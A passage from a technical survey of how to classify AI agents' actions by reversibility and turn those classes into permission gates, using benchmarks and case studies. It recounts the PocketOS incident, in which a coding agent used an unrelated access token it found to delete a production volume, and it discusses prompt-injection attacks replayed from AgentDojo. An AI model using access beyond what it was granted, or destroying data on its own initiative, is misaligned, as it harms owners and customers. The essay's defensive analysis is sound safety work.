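| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, then deleting it |
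| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data without a backup |

If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action the agent has taken, the agent runs the inverse. If it conflicts with a compensable action, some loss is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the user. Zhai and colleagues prove this directly from the definitions. They conclude that a better planner can't reduce these losses once the agent has acted, but better tools can, for example by offering a way to cancel.

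The name of the first class is misleading, and "read-only" is a better name. Its formula is exec(a) ∘ exec(a) = exec(a), which means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a volume satisfies this formula, because a second deletion changes nothing more. A gate that used the formula instead of the definition in words would put deletion in the safest class.

Zhai and colleagues also turn the classes back into a number, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that if this share is ρ, a run of n steps will have an average of at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Suppose the shop's agent has four tools, which read files, edit files with saved copies, send email, and permanently delete data. ρ is 0.5, so the formula gives an average of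 at least five such actions in ten steps, but a ten-step job of reading and editing has none.

The classes themselves are more useful, because software can act on them. When the user changes an instruction, the program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. It then undoes the reversible actions from that point on, runs compensations for the compensable ones, handles the irreversible ones separately, and makes a new plan. In tests with simulated tools, this matched the quality of restarting from scratch while discarding about one fifteenth as many completed steps. The researchers had labelled every tool in advance, so the tests don't show whether anyone would label real tools correctly.

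Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, uses only two classes. An action is reversible if the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's calls, holds a recent snapshot of the affected object and can restore it without outside help. All other actions are irreversible. The runtime classifies a command by the route it takes, not by analysing its effect on the disk. For example, a file change is reversible if it goes through a buffer, where the runtime can still discard it, but irreversible if it is made directly.

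Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, describe an agent that operates ordinary applications through their screens. It marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and its rollback window flags the steps that it can't automatically compensate for. These three systems disagree about one of the most common things agents do:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Metere | Yang and colleagues |
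|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a draft | Reversible | Reversible, with a snapshot | Reversible |
| Send a message | Compensable | Irreversible | Compensable |
| Make a final payment | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |

The disagreement comes partly from the number of classes, since Metere has no class for an action that someone can partly make up for. But even with more classes, it would be wrong to put all messages in one. A correction is an acceptable substitute when the shop's agent emails the wrong opening hours, but it doesn't help when the agent emails the customer list to an outsider.

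### Computing a tool's class from its effects

In the systems above, somebody assigns a class to each kind of action. *L3M* instead derives the class in four steps from the operations that a tool can perform.

First, the runtime gives tools no direct access to files, networks or other programs. Tools must go through *effect classes*, each of which covers one kind of interaction with the outside world, such as writing files or pushing code to a remote server. If an agent writes its own tool and leaves out an effect class that the tool uses, the tool fails an automatic check and never runs.

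Second, every effect class has an *undo ceiling*, the most recovery that the runtime can guarantee for operations in that class. From strongest to weakest, the ceilings are read-only, reversible, agent-reversible and irreversible. "Agent-reversible" means that the runtime can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change.

Third, the runtime gives the tool the weakest ceiling among its effect classes. It therefore treats a tool that writes files (reversible) and runs shell commands (irreversible) as irreversible.

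Fourth, the ceiling sets the tool's tier, which helps decide whether a call needs review. The tiers are jail for read-only, tame for reversible, feral for agent-reversible and wild for irreversible. The one exception is that a tool counts as tame even if nobody can undo what it does, provided the owner has limited in advance what each of its effect classes can reach.

| Tool | Weakest undo ceiling | Has the owner limited its reach? | Tier |
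|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files | Reversible | Yes | Tame |
| Push code to approved servers | Irreversible | Yes | Tame |
| Edit files and run shell commands | Irreversible | Not for the shell | Wild |

A gate that needs to know about recovery should therefore read the ceiling and not the tier.

A tool's author may declare the tool harder to undo than its effect classes imply. If an author declares a tool easier to undo than they imply, the runtime will not start. An effect class that isn't in the list counts as irreversible and unlimited. This currently applies to the class for signing requests to Amazon's cloud services.

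People still choose the ceilings, but L3M's developers must support a ceiling of "reversible" with a proof that the undo restores exactly the earlier state. They wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proof for file edits concerns a model of a single write. Whether the real software matches that model depends on code that the developers trust and on the assumption that Git, which stores the old contents, returns what it saved.

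### Hints that a supplier declares

By contrast, the tool's supplier declares the four hints in the Model Context Protocol, which were introduced in a March 2025 revision. If the supplier declares none of them, the defaults describe a tool that changes things, may do so destructively, isn't safe to repeat, and reaches outside systems. These defaults are cautious, much like L3M's treatment of an unlisted effect class.

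The two designs differ once the supplier fills in the hints. A supplier can mark a tool that deletes volumes as read-only, since the protocol doesn't guarantee that hints describe a tool's behaviour. The protocol's specification therefore requires client software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for programmers, states more strongly that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers.

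A gate could reasonably relax that rule in one direction and believe an unknown supplier's hint that a tool is destructive. Believing that hint does little harm even if it is wrong, whereas believing a false claim that the tool is harmless could do a great deal. L3M has the same asymmetry, since a tool's author can only move the tool to a worse class.

Trusting the supplier isn't enough, because even an honest one may not know where each customer keeps its backups. "Destructive" also doesn't mean "irreversible". Deleting a file that has a saved copy is destructive but reversible. A supplier could fairly mark an email tool as non-destructive because sending an email destroys nothing, but once the recipient has read the email, that can't be undone.

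### The worst member of a sequence

The usual way to combine reversibility classes is to give a sequence the class of its worst member:

class(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = the worst of class(a₁), class(a₂), …, class(aₙ).

L3M applies this rule to the effect classes in a tool. Because an agent can write a tool that carries out many operations in a row, the rule also covers sequences. A sequence of reversible moves counts as reversible however long it is, which avoids the problem with Iyer and Babu's penalties, where four moderately risky moves outweighed one deletion.

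The records for a sequence of actions combine field by field. To undo the whole sequence, the owner needs every party named in any of the records and has to act before the earliest deadline. She pays the sum of the costs and is left with whatever the individual recoveries don't undo.

Both methods assume that the recoveries don't interfere with each other, and the shop's volume and its only backup show what happens when they do. Suppose the two hold the same data. The class of each deletion depends on what exists when the agent makes the call:

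| What exists before the call | Delete the volume | Delete the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Reversible, by copying the backup | Reversible, by copying the volume |
| Only the volume | Irreversible | Nothing to delete |
| Only the backup | Nothing to delete | Irreversible |

A designer who labels each deletion in advance, while both copies exist, will probably use only the first row. Under the worst-member rule, the pair of deletions then counts as reversible, even though nobody can recover the data after both.

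The rule can also overestimate irreversibility. Deleting a volume that has no backup is irreversible, so the rule also classes backing up the volume and then deleting it as irreversible. But that sequence is reversible, and it's what a careful agent should do. This mistake interrupts the owner unnecessarily, whereas she could lose her data if the rule underestimated irreversibility.

Idempotence causes similar trouble. Copying the live order file over the archive is safe to repeat, and so is emptying the live file. An agent that copies the file and then empties it has archived the orders. If it repeats both steps, it copies the empty file over the archive and destroys the orders.

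### What a sound rule has to know

Classifying each action in the state in which it will run makes the worst-member rule safe for strictly reversible actions. Suppose two actions take the shop from state 0 to state 1 and then to state 2. If the agent can get from state 2 back to state 1, and from state 1 back to state 0, it can undo both. In the example, the second deletion is irreversible by the time the agent requests it, so the sequence is irreversible too.

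This argument requires each undo to restore the whole earlier state, including everything needed to undo earlier actions, and compensation may not do that. Suppose the agent deletes two volumes, a data-recovery firm can restore either one acceptably for $5,000, and the owner has $6,000. Each deletion is compensable, even after both have happened, because she still has all her money. But once she has paid to recover one volume, she can't afford to recover the other. This problem would be visible in the records, where the costs add up to $10,000, but not in the classes.

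A gate therefore has to track what recovery depends on. After the agent deletes the volume, the gate could record that restoring it requires the backup. Before allowing any later call, the gate would check whether the call destroys or uses up anything recorded as necessary for recovery, and it would treat deleting the backup as irreversible.

To make such a list, the gate needs the location of each copy. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so a single call deleted both the data and its backups. Gray recommended keeping the log of undo information on several devices that fail independently, and the same advice applies to backups. The gate also needs the age of each copy. If a faulty edit damaged the volume yesterday, last week's backup may be the only good copy, and deleting it would then be irreversible even though the volume still exists.

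An action's class can also change over time, even if nobody does anything. For example, L3M can undo a file edit only until Git clears out the old contents. The gate would have to drop expired recoveries from its list and warn the owner before an important one expires.

Other people's reactions are the hardest part of the state to track. If an agent sets a wrong price for an hour, it can restore the old one, but customers may already have ordered at the wrong price. Korth and colleagues face this problem in databases, where the system can at least record which transactions read the faulty value. Nobody keeps such a record of who remembers a web page or forwards an email.

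A simpler approach is to keep the means of recovery out of the agent's reach. In L3M, only the runtime writes the journal that it uses to undo edits. If the shop's backups are in an account the agent can't access, the agent can't make the second deletion. The gate can then use a fixed class for the first deletion, as long as the backups are recent and complete.

### Arguments for and against types

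The main argument for types is that they prevent the implicit trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. With types, the owner can still allow irreversible actions, but someone has to write a rule permitting them.

Like SSVC's decision tree, types give a reason that people can check. If a gate blocks a deletion because no other copy of the volume exists, the owner can look for one.

Metere makes a related argument about levels of trust in an agent's skills (packages of instructions and scripts). With a continuous score, an agent could "argue itself into permission gradients", whereas a fixed set of levels forces a decision that people can audit and revoke. The same could be true of reversibility. Persuasive wording might get a language-model scorer to lower its score from 0.62 to 0.58 without anyone noticing, but a change from irreversible to reversible would stand out in a log. This argument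 is not based on measurements, and an agent might still persuade a scorer to change the class.

The most practical objection is that classes are coarse. L3M puts every shell command in its worst tier, wild, including one that only searches files for the word "TODO". In its developers' tests, a reviewing model eventually judged about 90 percent of shell commands safe, which suggests that most calls in that tier were harmless, if the reviewer was right. When the agent avoided the tier altogether and used only tame and read-only tools, it solved 27.0 percent of 37 tasks within three attempts, compared with 41.7 percent when it could also use the shell without review.

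Designers can replace a broad tool with narrower ones. L3M, for example, has a separate tool for searching files, which needs no review because it can only read. But somebody has to build each narrow tool, and the lower success rate suggests that the existing ones don't yet cover everything people use a shell for.

Classes don't rank the actions within them, so a gate also needs a separate estimate of severity. For example, a thank-you note and an email that leaks a customer list are both irreversible. A record can help rank compensable actions, since an owner can compare a $40 recovery with a $5,000 one, but most of its fields are empty for irreversible actions. Metere expects that if the gate asked a person about every irreversible action, people would soon approve everything without reading it.

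The objection that people still set the labels by hand is also correct. L3M's developers rate about two dozen main effect classes instead of every tool, which reduces the manual work but doesn't eliminate it. The best reply is that a class is a testable prediction. A tester can check a label of "reversible" by running the action on a copy of the system, running the undo, and comparing the result with the original. No similar test exists for a weight of 0.20. Yang and colleagues' system succeeded in four of six trials that required it to restore an earlier state.

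## Whether a declared class holds in practice

Running an undo on a copy of the system tests one label in one setting. To examine labels more widely, Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, compared the labels with the judgments of other people and programs, tested some undo methods, and applied a gate based on the classes to recorded agent runs.

### Five classes and three requirements

| Class | What recovery is possible | What the agent may do |
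|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action produces an accepted substitute at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
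| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

A class describes what happens if a call succeeds as requested. It applies to a particular *principal*, the actor whose existing powers of recovery count. A call is R1 only if a full record of the prior state exists, the principal already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

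When the shop's agent edits a product description that has a saved copy, the edit meets the first two requirements. It fails the third as soon as a customer reads the new text, so only an unpublished draft is safely R1. An audit log may record every change in full without giving the agent a way to reverse any of them.

Under the third requirement, disclosure limits how far an action can be undone, so deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. For incidental notifications, such as the emails guests receive when the agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, Waghmare and Sufi base the class on whether the agent can restore the calendar entry. They concede that a reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure would choose a higher class.

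Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for particular arguments. A rule should do this only when it recognises a form known to be safe. Checking that dangerous words are absent isn't enough, because a database query that begins with SELECT normally reads data but can call a function that changes it. A tool the classifier doesn't recognise gets R4.

An owner can also lower a class to R1 by having software save the prior state before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies. Saving the prior state cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier checks only that someone has declared the arrangement and that the save has been confirmed, so the owner still has to build the backup and make sure it is complete.

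### Comparing labels with other labels

The 536 tools come from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts 333 of them in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. AI systems helped draft and audit the labels, which the paper still describes as drafts.

Waghmare and Sufi first compared the registry with the hints that suppliers attach to their tools. They translated a read-only hint into R0. Of the remaining tools, they put those that reach outside systems in R4, then put the destructive ones among the rest in R3 and the others in R1. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. These 118 include all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, because no combination of hints translates into R2, the compensable class.

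For a gate that refers anything rated R2 or higher to a person, 61 of the 118 differences would change the decision. Using the hints would add a referral for 41 tools and remove one for 20.

The other 363 tools (75 percent) match, but 280 of those are labeled read-only in both sources. Of the 178 comparable tools that change something according to the registry, only 83 match, which is fewer than half. These figures don't show which source is right when the hint and the draft label differ, and both could be wrong even when they match.

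Suppliers' hints may not contain much information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the hints on 98,291 tools. About two thirds had a value for the destructive hint, but the hint doesn't apply to read-only tools. Only 12.9 percent of all tools had a value that applied, and 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so their census doesn't show whether the declarations match the tools' behaviour.

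Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, then reviewed 150 registry labels. He supplied nine ratings with explanations and approved, in batches, 139 that an AI had proposed. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
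| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review confirmed only one of the 31 R1 labels. This is the most worrying row because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first. Many of the differences come from the requirements for exact restoration, such as whether an outsider might see the change and who can reverse it.

The overall match rate of 51 percent also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74 percent. Neither figure measures accuracy, because AI systems helped produce both the labels and the ratings, and the two could share the same mistakes. In one case, the AI proposed R0 for a browser tool because it had overlooked an option for writing the output to a file.

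The classifier also passed all 738 checks of its rules for particular arguments. But Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows its rules and don't test whether the rules are right.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more independent check in *When Neither Side Confirms*. After language models had judged which tools were destructive, two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. The people agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless. Agreement between independent judges is better evidence than an assisted review, but everyone could still be wrong about what a tool does, and finding out requires running the tool and then trying to undo its effects.

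### Restoring a file after a colleague has edited it

Waghmare and Sufi began with text files. An agent edited a file, and sometimes a second writer edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways to reverse the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and using a *three-way merge*. A three-way merge compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions and removes only the agent's change. Each result below was the same for all four files tested.

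| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

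Putting back the whole file restores the original text in every row. A tester who only compared the file before the agent's edit with the file after the undo would pass this method every time, even when it had destroyed a colleague's work. A useful test has to include a later edit and check that it survives. It should compare the file after the undo with the file that would result from Korth and colleagues' hypothetical history, in which only the agent's action is missing.

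When somebody has edited the same line, even the merge stops, and a person has to resolve the conflict. A file edit that an agent could reverse alone at noon may therefore need human help by one o'clock, which would move it from R1 to R3 even though the tool and the saved copy haven't changed.

The colleague always finished editing before the recovery started. The tests don't show what happens if someone edits the file during it.

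### Undo commands that leave something behind

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six real tools for Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. They tested 16 scenarios, each with two pieces of text.

In Git, a *commit* saves a version of the project. The registry labels it R1 because a soft reset takes the project back one version without touching the files. This worked for ordinary commits, but not fully when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The reset left the files as they were before the commit but did not restore the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Because the documented undo was incomplete in this case, the R1 label needs a condition.

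The result was worse when a colleague committed after the agent did. Going back one version then removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking first that the newest commit was the agent's prevented this, but the agent's commit then stayed until someone dealt with it.

In SQLite, an agent can undo the creation of a table by dropping the table. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite keeps an empty internal table that wasn't there before. This trace is probably harmless, and it supports the registry's choice of R2 over R1. But if someone has added a row in the meantime, dropping the table restores the database's original state at the expense of that person's data.

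The tool for changing SQLite data has an R4 label. It commits each change before it reports success, so a later rollback command has no effect. The researchers could still reverse a change if they had saved the old value first. Their reverse update applied only if the row still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite later edits. R4 is therefore right for the tool as supplied but too severe for a deployment that saves old values.

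Whether a recovery counted as exact also depended on what the researchers compared. For Git, they left out its internal log of past positions, and for SQLite, they compared the data but not the file's layout on disk. These choices are sensible for an owner who cares about her data, but an investigator who needed the Git log would need a different test.

### Closing a browser tab

An agent that closes a browser tab may discard a half-written message. The registry labels closing a tab R3, and the assisted reviewer assigned R4 to a closely related tool that closes the browser. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages that stored text in different ways, closed the tab, and tried to recover the drafts.

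| How the page stores the draft | Open the address again, any of the three browsers | Restore the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restore the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved for the session only | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved locally after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, saved locally after the first edit only | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
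| Rich-text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Closing a tab can be harmless or can permanently erase the text in a form, depending on how the website's programmers built the form. Even drafts saved after every change disappeared when the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a separate user profile. No single label for "close tab" could be right in all these cases, but an agent could avoid losing the text by copying it elsewhere before closing the tab.

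The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the different results may not be due to the browser itself. The results show that some recovery claims fail under some conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails across tools in general, because the researchers chose all of these experiments to test particular labels.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

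In the recovery experiments, the researchers knew that the original action had succeeded, but an agent may not know this. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error. If it tries again, it may charge her twice, and if it issues a refund, it may pay back money that the shop never took.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how agents cope with lost confirmations, using 2,880 pairs of runs. In each pair, the same task was run once normally and once with a confirmation lost. Agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. When an agent completed the normal run, it also completed the disrupted one only 46.7 percent of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3 percent of trials.

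A request can carry a unique key so that the server recognises a repeat and ignores it. Agents recovered 53.5 percent of the time with these keys, compared with 42.8 percent with plain retries. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 24 percentage points because most of the servers ignored the keys. In the three tasks where the server used them, agents recovered every time. In five tasks with no protection, every plain retry caused a duplicate.

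Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped, with a recovery rate of 43.9 percent, because the log couldn't show whether the remote server had acted. This matters for any class that relies on a later correction. A payment may be compensable in principle, but the agent first has to find out whether it went through, which it can learn only from the server.

The main results come from two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the agents most companies use. Sah and colleagues report that commercial models showed the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

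### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

Waghmare and Sufi tested how their classes would work in a gate by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The runs came from two public test sets, with 1,046 from AgentDojo and 1,112 customer-service tasks from tau-squared-bench. In 949 of the AgentDojo runs, a simulated attacker had planted instructions. In total, 1,209 of the runs involved no attack.

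The gate refers calls rated R2 or higher to a person and tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out is rated R4 unless the owner has approved the destination. This addresses the customer-list leak, in which each step is acceptable on its own.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of those, the researchers could identify the action that carried it out.

| When the gate asks a person | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Questions in the 1,209 benign runs |
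|---|---|---|
| For actions rated high in severity | 9 | 1,087 |
| For anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The class-based gate catches 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with nine more questions. All 11 depend on the choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak, because the address that the agent requests can contain private data, which then reach whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi counted a fetch as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 attacks, the same number as the read/write rule.

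It is reasonable to treat a web request as a way for data to leave, but a read/write rule could take the same precaution by requiring confirmation for web requests after the agent has read something private. That rule would presumably catch the same 11 attacks, so the replay is better evidence for tracking what an agent has read than for using five classes instead of two.

The small rise in questions is also an average over very different tasks. The two rules produced the same number of questions in the 1,112 customer-service runs. The whole difference comes from the 97 benign AgentDojo runs, where the class-based gate produced 85 questions and the read/write rule produced 76. In the 21 of those runs that used Slack, a workplace messaging service, the numbers were 47 and 34, an increase of 38 percent. An owner whose agent mostly reads messages and opens links would notice the change.

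Waghmare and Sufi expected the classes to reduce the number of questions, but they report that this arm of the replay doesn't support that. Saving prior states didn't help much either. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for a private backup. Treating those as R1 removed 15 questions, but 14 of those questions were in runs that contained an attack.

Nobody answered these questions, because the runs were already over. In a live run, a refusal could have changed what the agent did next, or the person might have approved the attack. The replay also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to an action.

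### PocketOS

The labels in these tests reflect someone's expectations about recovery. In the PocketOS case, a company did not find out what it could recover until it needed to.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of PocketOS's system when it hit a credentials problem. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

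The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent the next day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Some newer customers had lost their accounts but were still being billed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

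Tom's Hardware quotes Crane announcing Railway's recovery of the data on 27 April. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer was running again "with all their data".

Crane believed the call had erased the backups, but Railway disagrees. Abdelwahab says the call made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

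#### For whom

| Who | On the day after the deletion | By 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Could restore nothing | Could restore nothing |
| PocketOS | Had a three-month-old backup and could rebuild some bookings by hand | Had its data back, through Railway |
| Railway | Didn't know whether it could recover the data | Had recovered the data |
| People who came to collect a car | Lost time, and perhaps the car | Nobody could give the time back |

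The deletion fails two of the three requirements for R1. A full record of the prior state existed, but neither the agent nor PocketOS had the authority to restore it. Outsiders had also already acted on the changed state by turning up for cars that the rental companies couldn't match to a booking. For PocketOS, recovering the data fits R3, since it took another company and an unpredictable amount of effort. The disruption at the rental counters was irreversible.

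The later-writer problem probably arose here too. The recovered database would have held data only up to Friday, but PocketOS and its customers had spent the weekend adding bookings to the older copy. Replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased those bookings, so somebody would have had to merge the two.

A gate has to assign a class before the call runs, when nobody knows how hard the provider will try to undo it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same programming interface and asked for help (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface did not.

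Anyone who had read that reply would have labelled the call R4. That would have been the right label for a gate, even though PocketOS got its data back, because Railway hadn't promised to recover anything and the other customer's thread ended without an offer to try. A class used to decide whether to permit an action should count only recovery that someone has committed to provide. Otherwise the label would depend on luck and, perhaps, on how much attention the customer's post attracts.

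#### Until when

The call's class then changed, although the call itself stayed the same. Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the programming interface, according to its changelog entry of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). An R4 label that was correct in mid-April was too severe by May, and a gate with a fixed list of labels would have kept using it. The opposite change would be more dangerous, because the gate would go on allowing a deletion that had become permanent.

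The 48-hour window also doesn't let the agent undo the deletion. In a support thread from that May, *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), Railway's automated assistant says the customer must use a restoration link sent to the account's email address. For an agent that can't read that mailbox, the deletion is R3, because a person has to restore the volume. If nobody does so within 48 hours, for example because the owner is on a three-day holiday, the deletion becomes R4 for anyone who has no other copy.

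The delay covers deleting a volume but not destroying the data inside it. Another customer, docrocket-mad, lost a production database to a database command and asked Railway, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A reply in the thread explains that Railway has safeguards for deleted volumes but can't reverse individual database commands, so it couldn't recover the data without the customer's own backups. The customer had copied the damaged database's files before restarting anything and was trying to reconstruct the data from the copies.

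In July, denseflux (2026) reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that an agent had connected a new program to the production database by mistake and overwritten it. The customer had no backups, and the subscription didn't include them. Railway's automated assistant replied that the company doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions", and that these include actions an agent takes on the user's behalf.

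Losing the order database would be equally bad for the shop's owner whether the agent deleted the volume or emptied the database inside it. On Railway, she would have two days to restore a deleted volume, but she could recover an emptied database only from a backup of her own, made before the agent started.

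## From a class or score to a decision

A designer who has a reversibility class and a severity estimate for each action still needs a rule that turns them into a decision. Four common rules lead to different decisions for the shop's agent.

Suppose someone has rated how bad a mistake would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent proposes to change every price on the first day of a sale, refund $400, email the customer list to an outsider, and delete a volume of old test data that has no backup.

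A *weighted sum* adds a penalty for the action's class to its severity. Here the penalty is 0 for a reversible action, 2 for a compensable one and 4 for an irreversible one, and the gate blocks any total of 8 or more. A *veto* blocks every irreversible action, whatever its severity. A *lexical order* ranks actions by class first, then by severity within each class. The gate blocks every action ranked at or above a cutoff, here a compensable action with a severity of 3. The *escalation* rule refers an action to a person if the action is irreversible or has a severity of 5 or more.

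| Action | Severity | Class | Weighted sum | Veto | Lexical order | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every price | 6 | Reversible | Allow (6) | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Refund $400 | 3 | Compensable | Allow (5) | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Email the customer list | 9 | Irreversible | Block (13) | Block | Block | Ask |
| Delete old test data | 1 | Irreversible | Allow (5) | Block | Block | Ask |

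All four rules stop the email from going out unattended, but they agree about nothing else.

If the volume holds old test data, the weighted sum correctly allows the deletion and the veto only wastes time. But an agent working in a test version of a system can still delete a production volume, as one did at PocketOS. If the severity rating of 1 is wrong and the volume holds the order database, the weighted sum still allows the deletion, while the veto stops it. A veto protects the owner from mistaken severity ratings, but it also blocks harmless irreversible actions.

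A veto gives no protection when an action is put in the wrong class. Suppose the volume does hold the order database, with a severity of 10, and the designer has classed its deletion as reversible because another account holds a backup. The weighted sum is 10, so the weighted-sum gate blocks the deletion. The veto allows it, which is safe only if the backup works.

A veto can also be temporary. *CoAgent* refuses a call to an unrecoverable tool until every agent ahead of the caller has committed its work, then notifies the caller that it may proceed.

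With a lexical order, severity matters only in the class where the cutoff falls, because everything in a better class passes and everything in a worse class fails. The gate in this example would therefore let an agent switch off a hospital's booking system for an hour but not send a thank-you note. The order is more useful for choosing between plans. It always ranks four reversible moves above one deletion, which Iyer and Babu wanted their weights to guarantee. For a gate, a separate severity limit for each class makes more sense. Limits of 8 for reversible actions, 4 for compensable ones and 1 for irreversible ones, for example, would block only the email.

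Escalation depends on the person who answers. Asking is worth the interruption if

p × L × d > c,

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance that the person notices the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. With a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, asking saves an average of $100 if she always notices and $10 if she notices one mistake in ten.

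### POLAR: a veto with a graded score

*POLAR* converts types of recovery into numbers and then uses the numbers as a veto. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance which of five relations apply:

| Relation | What it means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the action | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
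| Compensation | Another tool makes up for the action, but leaves a named loss such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The action reaches someone outside the system, for example by email | 0 |

The weight w, above 0 and at most 1, represents that person's confidence in the entry. She also sets the loss by hand. For example, with w at 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a compensable action scores 0.81.

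When an agent proposes one or more calls, the software looks for an undo step for each, working backward from the last call. It checks the conditions against the current records. The whole undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate refuses the proposal if that score is below 0.80 or if any call has no undo step. The software never runs the undo or simulates the result of the action, so the sequence is an untested hypothesis about recovery that someone can inspect.

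The weakest-step rule is the worst-member rule with numbers in place of classes, and it doesn't account for how losses add up. Ten actions that each leave a cancellation fee and score 0.81 have a combined score of 0.81. The software calculates a cumulative loss but uses it only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed.

In practice, the graded score works much like a set of classes. The 979 undo sequences that passed in one analysis had only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The choice of cutoff still affects how many decisions pass. In a separate run, 36.6 percent of the airline decisions with a possible undo reached the 0.80 cutoff, whereas 17.6 percent would have reached a cutoff of 0.85 and all would have reached 0.50. The hand-set losses seem to matter less, at least near the chosen values, since varying them for one agent changed the measured benefit by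 at most 0.053.

#### Results

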